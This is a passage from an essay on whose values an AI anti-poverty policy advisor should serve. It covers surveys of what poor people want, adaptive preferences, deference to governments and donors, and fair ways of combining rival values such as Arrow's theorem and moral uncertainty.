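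GiveWell tried again in 2025, paying $299,083 for a literature review and pilots of better methods, because it would ideally like its weights to be based on the preferences of the people its programmes affect (*IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*). IDinsight had respondents explain the questions back to the interviewer, gave them time to think, and tested ways of rewarding honest answers. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of this made the answers more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still said that no number of cash transfers could outweigh one more child's life. These refusals look less like simple confusion than they did in 2019, since better explanations didn't remove them, though respondents could still have been saying what they thought sounded right.

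### Whether people in poverty want cash

In late 2018, Stuti Khemani, James Habyarimana and Irfan Nooruddin asked about 3,800 people in rural Bihar, one of India's poorest states, how to spend extra public money in their area. Brookings' *What do poor people think about direct cash transfers?* reports that when the choice was between cash for poor people and health and nutrition services for children, 13% chose cash and 86% chose the services. When the alternative was better roads, 35% chose cash. The figures were the same among people with little or no schooling and among historically disadvantaged castes.

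This preference for public services may not be a clear guide for a ministry considering cash transfers. The Center for Global Development's *Do the Poor Want Cash Transfers or Public Services?* (2019) points out that respondents may have been comparing cash with services from a government that works. Nobody told them how much health care the money would buy. In Tanzania, where two-thirds of voters preferred public services to cash from gas revenues, an existing programme paid each household about $7 a month, or 4% of a secondary school teacher's salary. A parent might want a good school more than $7 a month, but still prefer the $7 to having it spent on 4% of a teacher's salary.

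The Bihar researchers don't claim to have measured stable preferences either. They suggest that people may have chosen health partly because the state had run its anti-poverty programmes badly. In a follow-up published by Brookings, *Outsized focus on cash transfers is missing the point*, Khemani wrote that the question had been about what cash might displace, not whether governments should pay it. The survey is therefore good evidence that people in Bihar value public health, but weak evidence on whether a particular cash programme is better than a particular clinic.

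Other findings seem to contradict the Bihar result. More than half of IDinsight's respondents chose cash over saving another child's life once the amount was large enough, and participants in ATD Fourth World's discussions described constant worry about money. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what people were asked. The cash in the Bihar question was for "poor people", so respondents may not have expected to receive any, and the alternative was a public health service, which a family can't easily buy for itself.

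A harder conflict is between what people say and what they do. IDinsight's respondents put a high value on preventing deaths, but studies of real purchases generally find that poor people will pay little for preventive medicine. They may doubt that it works, or not have the money at the time. An advisor would fund more medicine if it relied on the survey, and lean towards giving cash if it relied on purchases. It should find out why people aren't buying the medicine before it chooses.

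In the four-person country, A, B and C would choose Option 3 (clean water and child nutrition) if they think as most people in Bihar did. If each of them just wants the most cash, B and C will choose Option 1 and outnumber A. But if the poverty line is set at $2.38, C no longer has a say, and A and B disagree. Somebody therefore has to decide who counts as poor before an advisor can follow the people in poverty.

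### Preferences shaped by deprivation

Sen's worry about adaptive preferences applies even to a survey that records exactly what people want. Nussbaum shares it, and the argument has four steps:

1. People who are deprived for a long time often stop wanting what seems out of reach.
2. What they then say they want reflects what they have learned to expect, and may not reflect what would be good for them.
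3. An advisor that follows stated preferences will therefore do least for the people whom deprivation has taught to ask for least.
4. So the preferences of people in poverty should not decide what the advisor recommends.

Good evidence supports the first step for some people. Sen cites a health survey near Calcutta after the Bengal famine of 1943, in which widows complained of poor health far less often than widowers, although the widows were unlikely to have been healthier. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and saw nothing wrong with their situation until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. People in poverty also recognise the problem. ATD Fourth World reports that they may underestimate their own knowledge and skills because society ignores what they contribute.

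The first step is much weaker as a generalisation about poor people. In the World Bank's three cities, the poorest third felt about as much in control of their lives as everyone else. A critic could call this an adaptation too, but then both complaint and contentment would count as signs of damage, and no answer could show that someone's preferences are her own.

The philosopher Serene Khader mainly disputes the steps that follow. She points out that people often accept one deprivation to protect something else. A woman who eats after her husband and sons may know that she is hungry, but also that demanding an equal share could end her marriage and leave her without a home. An outsider who concludes that she doesn't value food has misunderstood the trade-off she is making, and may leave her worse off if he overrides her choice.

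On Khader's account, a person's preference is suspect when it conflicts with her basic flourishing, when she formed it in bad conditions, and when she would probably change it after reflection and in better conditions. Checking the last criterion requires talking to her, or improving her conditions and seeing what she then wants. A suspicion of adaptive preference is therefore a reason to ask more questions, and it does not permit anyone to decide for her.

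If most women in a district tell an AI advisor that they don't need a maternity clinic, the advisor should ask whether they would use one that was free, close by and staffed by women. If many say yes, their first answer was about the clinics they knew. If they still refuse, the advisor can report its concern about deaths in childbirth, but it has no grounds for recording their refusal as a yes.

Khader's approach still needs an outside standard, because someone has to define basic flourishing before anyone can call a preference suspect. She wants that standard to be minimal and open to argument across cultures. Even so, an advisor could apply it unfairly by questioning why a herder wants to keep his cattle but never why a minister wants a motorway.

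The case for letting officials decide instead also depends on their judgement being less distorted than poor people's. In another of the World Bank's experiments, staff read identical data more accurately when they thought it was about a skin cream than when they thought it was about minimum wages. Those who favoured more equal incomes did worst when the data showed that minimum wages increased poverty. If circumstances have shaped everyone's judgement, adaptive preferences are a reason to check what poor people say against other evidence, but they don't show that officials should decide for them.

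### Who gets to speak

Professionals' answers depend on how a question is worded, just as villagers' do. The World Bank asked its staff to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble in an imaginary epidemic. When it described the results as lives saved, 75% chose the certain outcome, but only 34% did when it described the same results as deaths. Framing effects therefore give a ministry no special reason to prefer its experts' judgement to that of people in poverty, but they are a reason to word questions in several ways and to distrust any recommendation that depends on the wording.

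Disagreement among poor people is harder to deal with, because they may actually want different things, and asking better questions won't change that. When two groups in a village want different programmes, the advisor can't choose between them just by following the people in poverty. It also needs a rule for combining their views.

Local leaders often offer to resolve the disagreement by speaking for everybody. The Bihar researchers asked village politicians which issue would matter most for winning elections. The largest group, 35%, named social harmony, and only 14% named health, the option most residents had preferred to cash, jobs or roads. This suggests that an advisor that consulted only village heads would hear different priorities, though it doesn't prove that the politicians misrepresent anyone, because they were answering a different question than the residents.

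An open meeting may not solve this, because any method that relies on people turning up is likely to miss the most isolated. In Tanzania, an old woman told ATD Fourth World's researchers that her neighbours don't invite her to weddings because they know she can't contribute money. She may not come to a village consultation either, or may not speak if she does.

Children make up more than half of the people UNDP counts as poor, and surveys of trade-offs mostly cover adults. IDinsight's respondents put young children's lives first, so adults don't always neglect children. But participants in Bangladesh described parents who force young daughters to marry early for a dowry, and those parents can't be trusted to speak for their daughters. Older children can answer for themselves, but people who aren't born yet can't. An advisor that followed only today's preferences would therefore give the effects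 of a dam or a depleted aquifer on future people only as much weight as today's adults do.

### Interviewing millions of people, or simulating them

An AI system that could interview people cheaply by phone, in their own languages, would reduce sampling error. If the 3,800 people in Bihar were a simple random sample, the margin of error on the 13% who chose cash would be about one percentage point. With a million people, it would be less than a tenth of a point. But changing the alternative from child health to roads moved the result by 22 points, so if a million interviews used one badly chosen question, we would learn very precisely how people answer that question but little else.

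AI interviews could help more by varying the questions. The system could tell each person what a given budget would buy, as the Center for Global Development's critique recommends, and then change the amounts or the wording for others. The advisor could report which preferences stay the same in every version. It could also look separately at small groups, such as widows or herders, because a survey of a few thousand people includes very few of them.

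But IDinsight's pilots give little reason to think a more patient interviewer would get consistent answers. IDinsight now recommends more deliberation and collective reflection, which a million private phone calls don't provide. Phone interviews also miss people who don't own a phone, and a woman who borrows her husband's may have to answer while he listens.

Simulation would replace the interviews. A developer would describe, say, a Kenyan widow with three children and no land to a language model and ask it what she would choose. Wein (2026), in *Good evidence as a starting point for more democratic technology*, argues that policymakers can't simply ask AI about citizens' values, because a particular group of people did most of the training. He notes that Anthropic, which writes a "constitution" of values for its models, has relied mainly on a poll of Americans, and that its later study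 of 81,000 people covered only existing users. Those users probably include few people who live on $1.00 a day.

The World Bank's staff survey suggests how a simulation could go wrong. Professionals publish far more about the beliefs of people in poverty than those people publish themselves. A model trained mainly on what professionals write could repeat their mistakes and present them as the views of people in poverty. The Nairobi and Bihar results would be a poor test because they are public and the model may have been trained on them. A developer would need to test it against a new, unpublished survey from the country where the ministry wants to use it.

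A model that simulates survey answers would need to match more than the average. It could reproduce the average value that IDinsight's respondents put on a child's life and still miss that 38% of them refused the trade. Its errors might also be largest for the groups that have the least written about them. Simulated answers could still help find confusing questions before interviewers go into the field, because a mistake at that stage would do little harm.

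All of this concerns the knowledge claim. Even a perfect simulation would not satisfy the authority claim, because predicting that B would agree to a policy is different from B agreeing to it. B could authorise a system to answer for him, as people sometimes authorise a relative, but he would have to know about the arrangement and be able to end it.

People also use evidence about their lives to press governments to act. Wein describes IDinsight's research with women who process fish in Senegal. The women said that industrial overfishing and a lack of legal recognition were hurting their livelihoods. He says the findings had an impact because the women's own network and Greenpeace Africa used them to press the government for legal protection. A ministry that simulated the women's answers might have learned about the overfishing, but it would have faced no pressure to act.

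## The case for serving governments and their citizens

When people want different things, most countries leave the decision to a government. Advocates of serving governments and their citizens think an AI policy advisor should respect that arrangement. Anti-poverty policy taxes some people, regulates others and moves money between them, so the political community that has to live under it should set its aims. The advisor should therefore work for that community's accountable representatives, forecasting the effects of each option and leaving the choice of aims to them.

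Citizens can take a ministry to court and vote the government out, but they have no such hold over a software developer in another country. Supporters of this view can make this argument even if they think a ministry may pick a worse programme than a foreign economist would. Government leaders, companies and researchers who met in May 2026 similarly said that every AI-supported decision needs a clearly accountable human owner, according to Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026).

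On this view, the advisor's recommendation for the four-person country depends on what the government wants. If parliament has told the ministry to reduce the headcount, the advisor recommends Option 1, which brings B and C to the poverty line. If the ministry asks for the fuel subsidy, the advisor should point out that Options 1 and 2 match or beat it on all three consumption measures of poverty. If the government still wants the subsidy, the advisor should help run it, even though a welfare maximiser would consider the subsidy a waste of money.

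### Where a government's authority comes from

In international law, a government's authority comes from self-determination. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights begins with the right of all peoples to "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". But that right belongs to peoples, and a government can only claim to exercise it on their behalf.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the philosopher John Rawls argues that better-off peoples have a duty to assist societies that lack the institutions, skills or resources to govern themselves decently. The duty lasts until those societies can run their own affairs and secure basic human rights, which for Rawls include the means of subsistence. It ends then even if they are still much poorer than others.

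Rawls defends this cut-off with two imaginary countries that start out equally rich. One saves and industrialises, while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life. Decades later, the first is twice as rich as the second. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax the industrial country to compensate the pastoral one for a choice its people made freely.

Cosmopolitans, who think people owe each other justice regardless of nationality, object that a child born in the pastoral country had no say in its choices. Rawls himself argued that a child's prospects shouldn't depend on her parents' class, and cosmopolitans see no reason to treat her country differently. If Pogge is right about global rules, much of the gap between countries doesn't result from national choices. A defender of Rawls can reply that a country hardly governs itself if outsiders cancel the results of its decisions. That is a good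 reason to let countries set their own policies, but it doesn't explain why a child should bear the consequences of a decision adults made before she was born.

The cut-off matters less for extreme poverty than for global inequality. Where people can't afford enough food, Rawls's duty has probably not ended, so he and the cosmopolitans would both support aid. But Rawls would want the aid to leave the country able to decide for itself. By that standard, an AI advisor has failed if the ministry can no longer draw up a budget without it, even if the budgets are good.

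In the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness (2005), donor and recipient governments endorsed a version of this idea called country ownership, the principle that a country receiving aid sets its own development priorities. Donors also had a practical motive, because governments often drop reforms they accepted only to get a loan.

### The strategy papers

The main trial of country ownership had begun six years earlier. In 1999 the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, started requiring Poverty Reduction Strategy Papers. A low-income country had to produce one to get debt relief and the lenders' cheapest loans. Both lenders wanted each government to write its own paper after consulting widely.

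Evaluators at both institutions published reviews in 2004 based on case studies of ten countries. The World Bank's *OED Review of the Poverty Reduction Strategy Process* describes a tension in making a country-driven process a condition for loans. Governments concentrated on finishing the documents they needed to get money, and paid less attention to improving how they planned and carried out policy. The Bank's management then presented each finished paper to its board, and people in the countries saw this as "Washington signing off" on a strategy that was supposed to be their own.

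The IMF's evaluation office found strong ownership of budgets and other macroeconomic policy only within a narrow circle of officials, with little discussion of alternatives outside it. Staff of the two lenders had to judge whether each paper was a sound basis for lending, and in practice they always approved it. But governments had to guess what the lenders would accept, partly from guidelines and partly from conversations with staff, according to the IMF's fuller account of the evaluation. Governments may have written what they expected the lenders to approve, so these approvals are weak evidence that governments were free to choose.

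An AI advisor could recreate this problem without anyone giving an order. If a ministry knows that a lender will check its budget with a particular system, it has a reason to submit a budget that the system will rate highly.

IMF staff often made the opposite mistake by taking country ownership as a reason to stay out of the public debate, which left people who might have questioned the official plan with less information. In the few countries where a broader debate took place, it improved policy. Respecting a country's right to choose is compatible with showing it several budgets and their likely effects. The evaluators wanted the IMF to help with alternative projections whenever a country asked for them.

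The strategy papers gave poverty more attention than earlier national plans had, and more people took part in writing them. School enrolment and vaccination rates improved, although maternal and infant mortality generally did not. The evaluators had too few years of results to judge the effect on poverty. By the lenders' own ratings, countries with strategy papers started with better policies and institutions than other low-income countries, but improved no faster. The World Bank's evaluators found that the approach helped most where government leadership was already strong, which suggests that outsiders can support country ownership more easily than they can create it.

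### One adviser for 194 countries

The IMF also advises nearly every government, including those that don't borrow from it. Its economists visit regularly and write reports that recommend, among other things, whether a government should tighten its budget through lower spending or higher taxes. This is the nearest precedent for one advisor serving many countries. *Reading the Fund* (Amgalan, Cohen-Setton and Korinek, 2026) used three language models to classify the advice in 5,618 reports on 194 countries, published between 1978 and 2025, and took the majority answer when the models disagreed. In a sample of 105 cases, the result matched human readers' judgement more than 90% of the time.

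| | Rich countries | Middle-income countries | Low-income countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to tighten this year or next | 73% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Advice to tighten over the medium term | 88% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Near-term advice changed since the last report | 29% | 18% | 16% | 20% |

The IMF's advice did vary with circumstances. The IMF was about 1.5 percentage points more likely to recommend tightening when an economy was running one percentage point further above its normal capacity. It was also more likely to do so when a country had more debt or needed a larger budget cut to stop its debt from growing.

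In low-income countries, the state of the economy had much less influence on the advice. Poor data may explain part of this. For most low-income observations, Amgalan and colleagues had to use a statistical filter to estimate how far the economy was from normal capacity, and noisy estimates can make responsive advice look rigid. But for 22 countries and territories, including Malawi, Sri Lanka and Yemen, the near-term advice never varied.

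Advice that never changes can still be right, since a government that overspends every year needs the same warning every year. Amgalan and colleagues studied what the IMF recommended, not whether countries that followed the advice did better. Their categories also record only the direction of the advice. A ministry could tighten its budget by cancelling a fuel subsidy for D or a nutrition programme for the children of A and B, and the study would count both as the same recommendation. The study is therefore good evidence that the IMF gave most countries similar advice, but it can't show whether that advice hurt poor people.

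The exact shares also depend on the method. In an earlier version of the study, which used different models, less of each report and a shorter period, Amgalan, Cohen-Setton and Korinek (2025) found that 72% of near-term advice was to tighten. They also found that IMF team leaders trained at universities with a Keynesian tradition were more likely to recommend support in a downturn than those trained in free-market departments. That difference was small in the 2026 version, so it would be unwise to rely much on the earlier result.

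### When one model advises forty ministries

Suppose forty ministries each have their own adviser, and each adviser has an independent one in ten chance of being badly wrong about next year's harvest. On average, four ministries get bad advice, and the chance that all forty do is practically zero. If all forty rely on one model that makes the same mistake everywhere, the average is still four, but there is a one in ten chance that every ministry is wrong at once. If the shared model repeated Gemini's apparent mistake about the Kenyan drought, ministries in many countries could send relief to the wrong households.

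Lenders and neighbours might rescue four countries from a food shortage caused by bad advice, but they could not rescue forty. The mistake would also take longer to notice, because no country would be following a different policy for comparison. Some advice also works only while few countries follow it. If one country grows more coffee, its farmers earn more, but if forty do, the world price falls.

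A shared model also has advantages, because its developer can correct an error once for everybody and it may make fewer errors to begin with. If its chance of a bad mistake is one in twenty, each minister has a good reason to prefer it to an adviser whose chance is one in ten. But if all forty ministers choose it, there is a one in twenty chance that they all make the same bad mistake. A regional body or lender might therefore pay for some variety in advisers, even if no single ministry would.

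Running several models helps only if they make different mistakes. The three models that read the IMF's reports could have misread them in the same way, and only the comparison with human readers could reveal this. Human experts share errors too. After the 2008 financial crisis, the IMF became more willing to recommend support for weak economies, especially in rich countries. If the newer approach is better, the IMF had been giving many countries worse advice for years.

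### Governments that don't speak for their poor

The case for serving governments assumes that they represent their citizens. In *The Tyranny of Experts* (2014), the economist William Easterly argues that by treating poverty as a technical problem, development experts have avoided asking whether this is true. A technical plan needs someone with the power to carry it out, so experts take it to whoever governs. If that is an autocrat, he gains money, a more capable administration and the prestige of expert approval, while the poor still lack the rights they would need to oppose him.

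Easterly describes how soldiers drove farmers in Uganda off their land in 2010 to make way for a forestry project backed by the World Bank. The Bank's charter requires it to stay out of politics, but Easterly thinks experts who claim to do so end up helping the people in power.

Even good advice can have this effect. A ministry can use a register of poor households to send them cash, but a ruler can also use it to cut off a village that supports the opposition. Refusing to help can also do harm. Children in autocracies need vaccines as much as children elsewhere, and withholding advice on vaccination is unlikely to bring about elections any sooner. Easterly's argument is therefore strongest against help that increases a ruler's control over people. An AI advisor could make this kind of help easier to get, because a ruler who wanted a plan for clearing farmers off their land used to need economists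 and surveyors, some of whom might have refused or told a journalist.

Rulers can also take aid money for themselves. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) compares the timing of World Bank payments with changes in foreign bank deposits. Its main sample covers the 22 countries most dependent on the Bank's aid between 1990 and 2010. When a country received aid worth 1% of its GDP, its deposits in havens such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands grew by 3.4% in the same quarter. Those deposits averaged 2.2% of GDP, so the increase was about 0.075% of GDP, or 7.5 cents per dollar of aid. Deposits in other financial centres, such as Germany and France, did not rise.

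Coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Deposits showed no unusual rise in the quarters before the aid arrived, and the result held when Andersen and colleagues left out periods of war, natural disaster and financial crisis. But the data don't show who owned the accounts. Local contractors might have been hiding their payments from the tax authorities, although the flows were smaller where local firms won more of the contracts. The flows were larger in more corrupt countries, as would be expected if rulers were stealing aid, but this difference was generally not statistically significant.

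The 7.5% estimate could be too high if contractors account for part of it. But *Do elites capture foreign aid?*, the researchers' UNU-WIDER summary, says it is more likely too low, because it leaves out money that people spent on property and luxury goods or hid behind shell companies.

The figure doesn't hold for all aid. When Andersen and colleagues widened the sample to 46 countries, the estimate fell to about 4%, and they could no longer rule out zero. For the seven most aid-dependent countries, it rose to about 15%. Even there, most of the money did not appear in offshore accounts, although this doesn't show that it reached the poor. Donors face what UNU-WIDER calls a "corruption conundrum", since aid is most likely to be diverted where people need it most.

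A ruler's control over the advisor's objective may matter more than a leak of this size. If 7.5% of the $1.20 disappears, the ministry still has $1.11, and Option 2 takes A to $2.11 a day. But if the ruler wants to please D and chooses the fuel subsidy, A gets nothing.

### Four kinds of government

An elected government has the strongest claim to the advisor's loyalty. If it prefers Option 1 to Option 2, the advisor should tell the minister that Option 1 would give A nothing, and then help with it anyway. Voters who disagree can remove the minister, and the advisor has no better claim to decide than they do.

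Suppose that A belongs to a minority and the elected government leaves her out year after year. Elections give her little protection, because B, C and D can outvote her every time. If policy belongs to everyone who lives under it, it belongs to A too, so supporters of this view can want the advisor to report the results for each group separately and to refuse to design a programme that excludes people because of who they are. Every budget disappoints somebody, and losing a vote isn't an injustice in itself, so supporters still need to say when neglect becomes exclusion. They will probably have to rely on universal rights for the answer, since majority rule doesn't provide one.

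An autocracy that reduces poverty is harder to judge. China, which has no competitive national elections, has had the largest fall in poverty in history. Its government may have wide support, but it has no election result to prove it. Rawls would tolerate some undemocratic governments if they respect basic human rights and consult every group in society. If a government meets those conditions, an advisor could help it with clinics or rural roads, but shouldn't present the ruler's priorities as the people's. Easterly would add that the ruler may deserve little of the credit, because poverty can fall when a government stops getting in people's way.

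A predatory regime uses the state to enrich itself, so it has no claim to speak for anyone else. The view implies that the advisor should serve the citizens, but they have no way to instruct it. Donors can bypass such a regime by paying charities to deliver food and medicine, and an advisor could help the charities decide where to work. This aid reaches people now but does little to build a state that could eventually provide these itself.

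Somebody has to decide whether a particular government is predatory, and governments change. A developer that graded forty governments before serving them would exercise political power over them. If the developer instead served any ministry that paid, it would treat a predatory regime the same as an elected government.

### Donors as rival principals

Donors also have a claim. Their money comes from taxpayers who can also vote and may have agreed to spend it abroad only because it was for the poor. A donor that provides $0.40 of the ministry's $1.20 can reasonably ask where its share goes, and the evidence on offshore deposits gives it good reason to check.

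But a donor can't easily control only its own money. Suppose the ministry planned to give A $0.50 of its own $0.80, and the donor insists that its $0.40 go to A. The ministry can cut its own payment to $0.10. A still gets $0.50, and the ministry has $0.40 more to spend on somebody else. To prevent this, the donor would have to supervise the whole budget, including the part its taxpayers didn't pay for.

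International lenders also have principals. Amgalan and colleagues cite research arguing that powerful member governments use international organisations to pursue their own strategic interests, but did not test whether this applies to the IMF's budget advice. A ministry that asks such a lender for neutral advice may get advice that other governments have helped to shape.

Donors and technology companies are also involved in how governments adopt AI. The UK's foreign ministry and Google were partners in the May 2026 meeting. According to Wilton Park, participants defined digital sovereignty less as self-sufficiency than as agency, choice and bargaining power. Bargaining power depends partly on who can read a ministry's questions. A donor that pays for the advisor and can see that the ministry has asked how it would cope without aid knows how weak the ministry's position is before they negotiate.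 The donor has a right to know how its money is spent, but that right doesn't extend to this information. If it wants a second opinion on the budget, it can pay for a separate advisor and publish that advisor's assumptions, so that the ministry and the country's voters can dispute them.

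## The case for combining rival values by a fair procedure

A finance ministry, its donors and the people of a poor district may each have a reasonable claim to set the advisor's objective, and none of them may ever persuade the others. The last of the five answers is that the advisor should follow principles that people with different values can all accept, or a procedure that they all consider fair, so that no group has to persuade the others first.

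Supporters of this view start from what Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the idea that people who reason carefully can still disagree about what matters, as the three judges of Sen's flute do. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applies this to AI. Even a developer who discovered the true moral theory couldn't prove it to everyone else, so if she built it into a system that advises forty governments, she would be imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel therefore asks which principles for AI people could accept as fair. He describes three ways to find them: an overlapping consensus, a veil of ignorance and social choice.

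### Three ways to find fair principles

An overlapping consensus is a set of principles that people support for different reasons. Two people may agree that no child should starve, one because human life is sacred and the other because hunger causes suffering. An advisor can act on the principle without deciding who has the better reason. Human rights are the leading candidate for such a consensus, since people have drawn on African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions to defend them.

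This only works if the agreement is real and specific enough to act on. Rights against violence have wide support, but an advisor can only use them to rule options out. Rights to food and health care would give more guidance, but they have less support. People can also agree on a word but disagree about its meaning. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 sets of ethical principles for AI and found that they converged on five ideas, including fairness. But their interpretations of these ideas differed widely, and few of the documents came from Africa, Central Asia or Latin America. In the four-person country, a consensus that children should have enough to eat supports Option 3 (clean water and child nutrition), but it doesn't help anyone choose between the two cash options.

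In Rawls's thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it, so nobody can favour their own position. In the version Gabriel uses, they don't know their own moral beliefs either. To use the method, an advisor must assume something about how people would handle the risk of turning out to be A.

Suppose that A, B, C and D had to vote on the dam before learning which of them they would be. The dam would double what C and D live on and halve what A lives on. Rawls thought people in this position would guard against the worst outcome, so they would reject the dam. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise their expected welfare. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, a halving removes that amount. A voter with an equal chance of being each person would then accept the dam, because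 her consumption is twice as likely to double as to halve.

Critics also object that the veil makes people abstract too much from real life. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a textbook chapter on justice, accepts that this criticism has merit but says the veil still helps because our own concerns can bias our view of what is just. That seems right for a ministry, which could use the veil to check a budget for favouritism without relying on it to set the whole budget.

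Social choice theory is the study of rules, such as voting systems, that turn many people's views into one decision. People can use these rules without agreeing about values. They only have to agree on whose views count and which rule to use, though even choosing a rule is difficult.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose a budget committee in the four-person country has three members. One wants to reduce the headcount, one puts the poorest person first, and one wants to remove as many shortfalls in capability as possible. Leaving aside the fuel subsidy, they rank the options like this:

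| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount view | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
| Poorest-first view | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 1 |
| Capability view | Option 3 | Option 1 | Option 2 |

Each ranking makes sense by itself. The headcount member ranks Option 1 first because only it lowers the headcount, by bringing B and C to the poverty line, and prefers Option 2 to Option 3 because cash at least narrows the poverty gap. The poorest-first member wants to give all the money to A, and puts Option 1 last because A gets nothing from it. The capability member puts Option 1 ahead of Option 2 because Option 1 lifts two people over a threshold, while Option 2 leaves A below it.

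Two of the three members prefer Option 1 to Option 2, two prefer Option 2 to Option 3, and two prefer Option 3 to Option 1. Whatever the committee picks, a majority would prefer another option. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century.

If the committee votes on two options at a time and keeps the winner, the order of the votes decides the result. When it starts with Options 1 and 2, Option 1 wins and then loses to Option 3. When it starts with Options 2 and 3, Option 2 wins and then loses to Option 1. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so an advisor that sets the agenda can choose the outcome without voting.

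### What Arrow proved

A better voting rule might seem to solve this. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that none can, if the rule has only people's rankings to work with. When there are at least three options and two voters, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
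- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail over everyone else's.

The committee's circle shows how the proof works. A consistent group ranking without ties must contradict at least one of the three majorities. If the rule ranks Option 1 above Option 3 when only the headcount member prefers that order, the third condition requires it to do so whenever she alone prefers that order, regardless of what anyone thinks about other options.

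Her power to put Option 1 above Option 3 then extends to other pairs. Suppose she ranks Option 1 above Option 3 and Option 3 above Option 4, while the other two members rank Option 3 above Option 4 and Option 4 above Option 1. The rule puts Option 1 above Option 3 because she does, and Option 3 above Option 4 because everyone does. To be consistent, it must put Option 1 above Option 4, although both her colleagues disagree. Arrow's proof repeats this kind of step until one person decides every pair.

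The committee can't avoid the problem by declaring a tie whenever the vote is two to one. Suppose the ministry adds a version of Option 1 that makes the same payments a month later. Everyone prefers prompt payment, but the headcount and capability members prefer either version to Option 2. Both versions would then tie with Option 2, so Option 1 would have to tie with a version of itself that everyone thinks is worse.

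### Ways around the theorem

The committee can give up Arrow's third condition by using a Borda count, in which each member gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it. The original three options tie with three points each. If the ministry adds the late version, which nobody wanted, Option 1 wins with six points, ahead of Option 3 with five, Option 2 with four and the late version with three.

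Alternatively, the committee can collect richer information. Rankings don't show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another, so members could score each option out of ten:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount view | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Poorest-first view | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Capability view | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 11 | 16 |

With these invented scores, Option 3 wins by a point. But adding the scores makes sense only if a point is worth the same to each member, and many economists doubt that anyone can make such comparisons between people. Members can also lie about their scores. The headcount member prefers Option 2 to Option 3, and if she gives Option 2 a ten, it wins with 20 points. The committee could score the gains to A, B, C and D instead of its own opinions, as a welfare maximiser would, but its members disagree about how to score those gains.

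The committee can also restrict the options. Majority voting works well with only two, but whoever removes the third option picks the winner. Without Option 1 the committee chooses Option 2, without Option 2 it chooses Option 3, and without Option 3 it chooses Option 1. A more neutral restriction is to vote on a single quantity, such as how much of the $1.20 goes to A. If the members' ideal amounts are nothing, $0.60 and $1.20, and each prefers amounts closer to her ideal, $0.60 beats every alternative. This helps when people disagree about one quantity, but it would be a bad way to settle the committee's dispute because it leaves out the water and nutrition that one member cares about most.

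The simplest solution is to let a chair decide when majority preferences form a cycle. She isn't a dictator in Arrow's sense, because her view doesn't count when there is a clear winner. But she decides the closest disputes, so the others should be able to remove her. An AI advisor that broke ties with a default setting would fill the chair's role without having been elected.

People who disagree about the options may also disagree about the rule for choosing among them, since each person can work out which rule favours her. The best response is probably to choose the rule before anyone knows which options will come up. This acts as a weak veil of ignorance, although someone who expects to be in the minority every year will still know which rules are bad for her.

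### When one adviser is unsure

The committee's members are each sure of their own view, but a single adviser may be unsure which of the three views is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. She might, for example, give the headcount view a 40% chance of being right, the poorest-first view 35% and the capability view 25%.

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that when moral theories can be compared, she should maximise expected choiceworthiness. In symbols:

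EC(o) = Σ pᵢ × CWᵢ(o)

Here pᵢ is her confidence in theory i, and CWᵢ(o) is how good option o is according to that theory. With the scores in the table, Option 1 gets 5.25, Option 3 gets 4.60 and Option 2 gets 3.90, so she should choose Option 1.

The scores are again the weak point. The table scores every theory from 0 to 10, but a supporter of the capability view might say that malnourished children matter far more than anything at stake under the other theories. If the capability scores count double, Option 3 gets 7.10 and Option 1 gets 6.50. The three theories don't show whether doubling is right, because each ranks options by its own standard and gives no way to convert its scores into those of another. Giving every theory the same range stops any of them from dominating, but it assumes that none has more at stake. Without a common range, a theory that the adviser considers only 1% likely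 can determine the result if its scores are large enough.

The moral parliament, an idea from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, needs no common scale. The adviser imagines a parliament that gives each theory seats in proportion to her confidence in it, here 40, 35 and 25. The delegates debate, bargain and vote. But if they only vote on the options in pairs, the circle returns. Option 1 beats Option 2 by 65 seats to 35, Option 2 beats Option 3 by 75 to 25, and Option 3 beats Option 1 by 60 to 40.

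Bargaining helps when the parliament has several decisions to make. The capability delegates could concede this year's vote on cash in return for votes on next year's school meals. They would only need to compare the two issues by their own standard. In Bostrom's version, delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning were its share of the votes, so a majority has a reason to bargain with small parties. The result still depends on the bargaining rules, and nobody has shown which rules are right.

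An adviser who is unsure which values are right can weight rival views much as a divided committee would, but the weights mean different things. The committee's weights are votes, while the adviser's are her estimates of how likely each view is to be correct. If 90% of a district opposes secondary school for girls, she has no reason to become 90% confident that they are right, but even certainty that they are wrong wouldn't entitle her to cast their votes for them.

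An AI system that divides its confidence among five moral theories has not consulted anyone by doing so. This may be a sensible way for its developer to hedge, but the people of the district can't object to the theories' weights or replace their delegates. Better arguments might resolve the adviser's uncertainty, but a committee may have to accept that its members will always disagree.

### Trying out fair procedures

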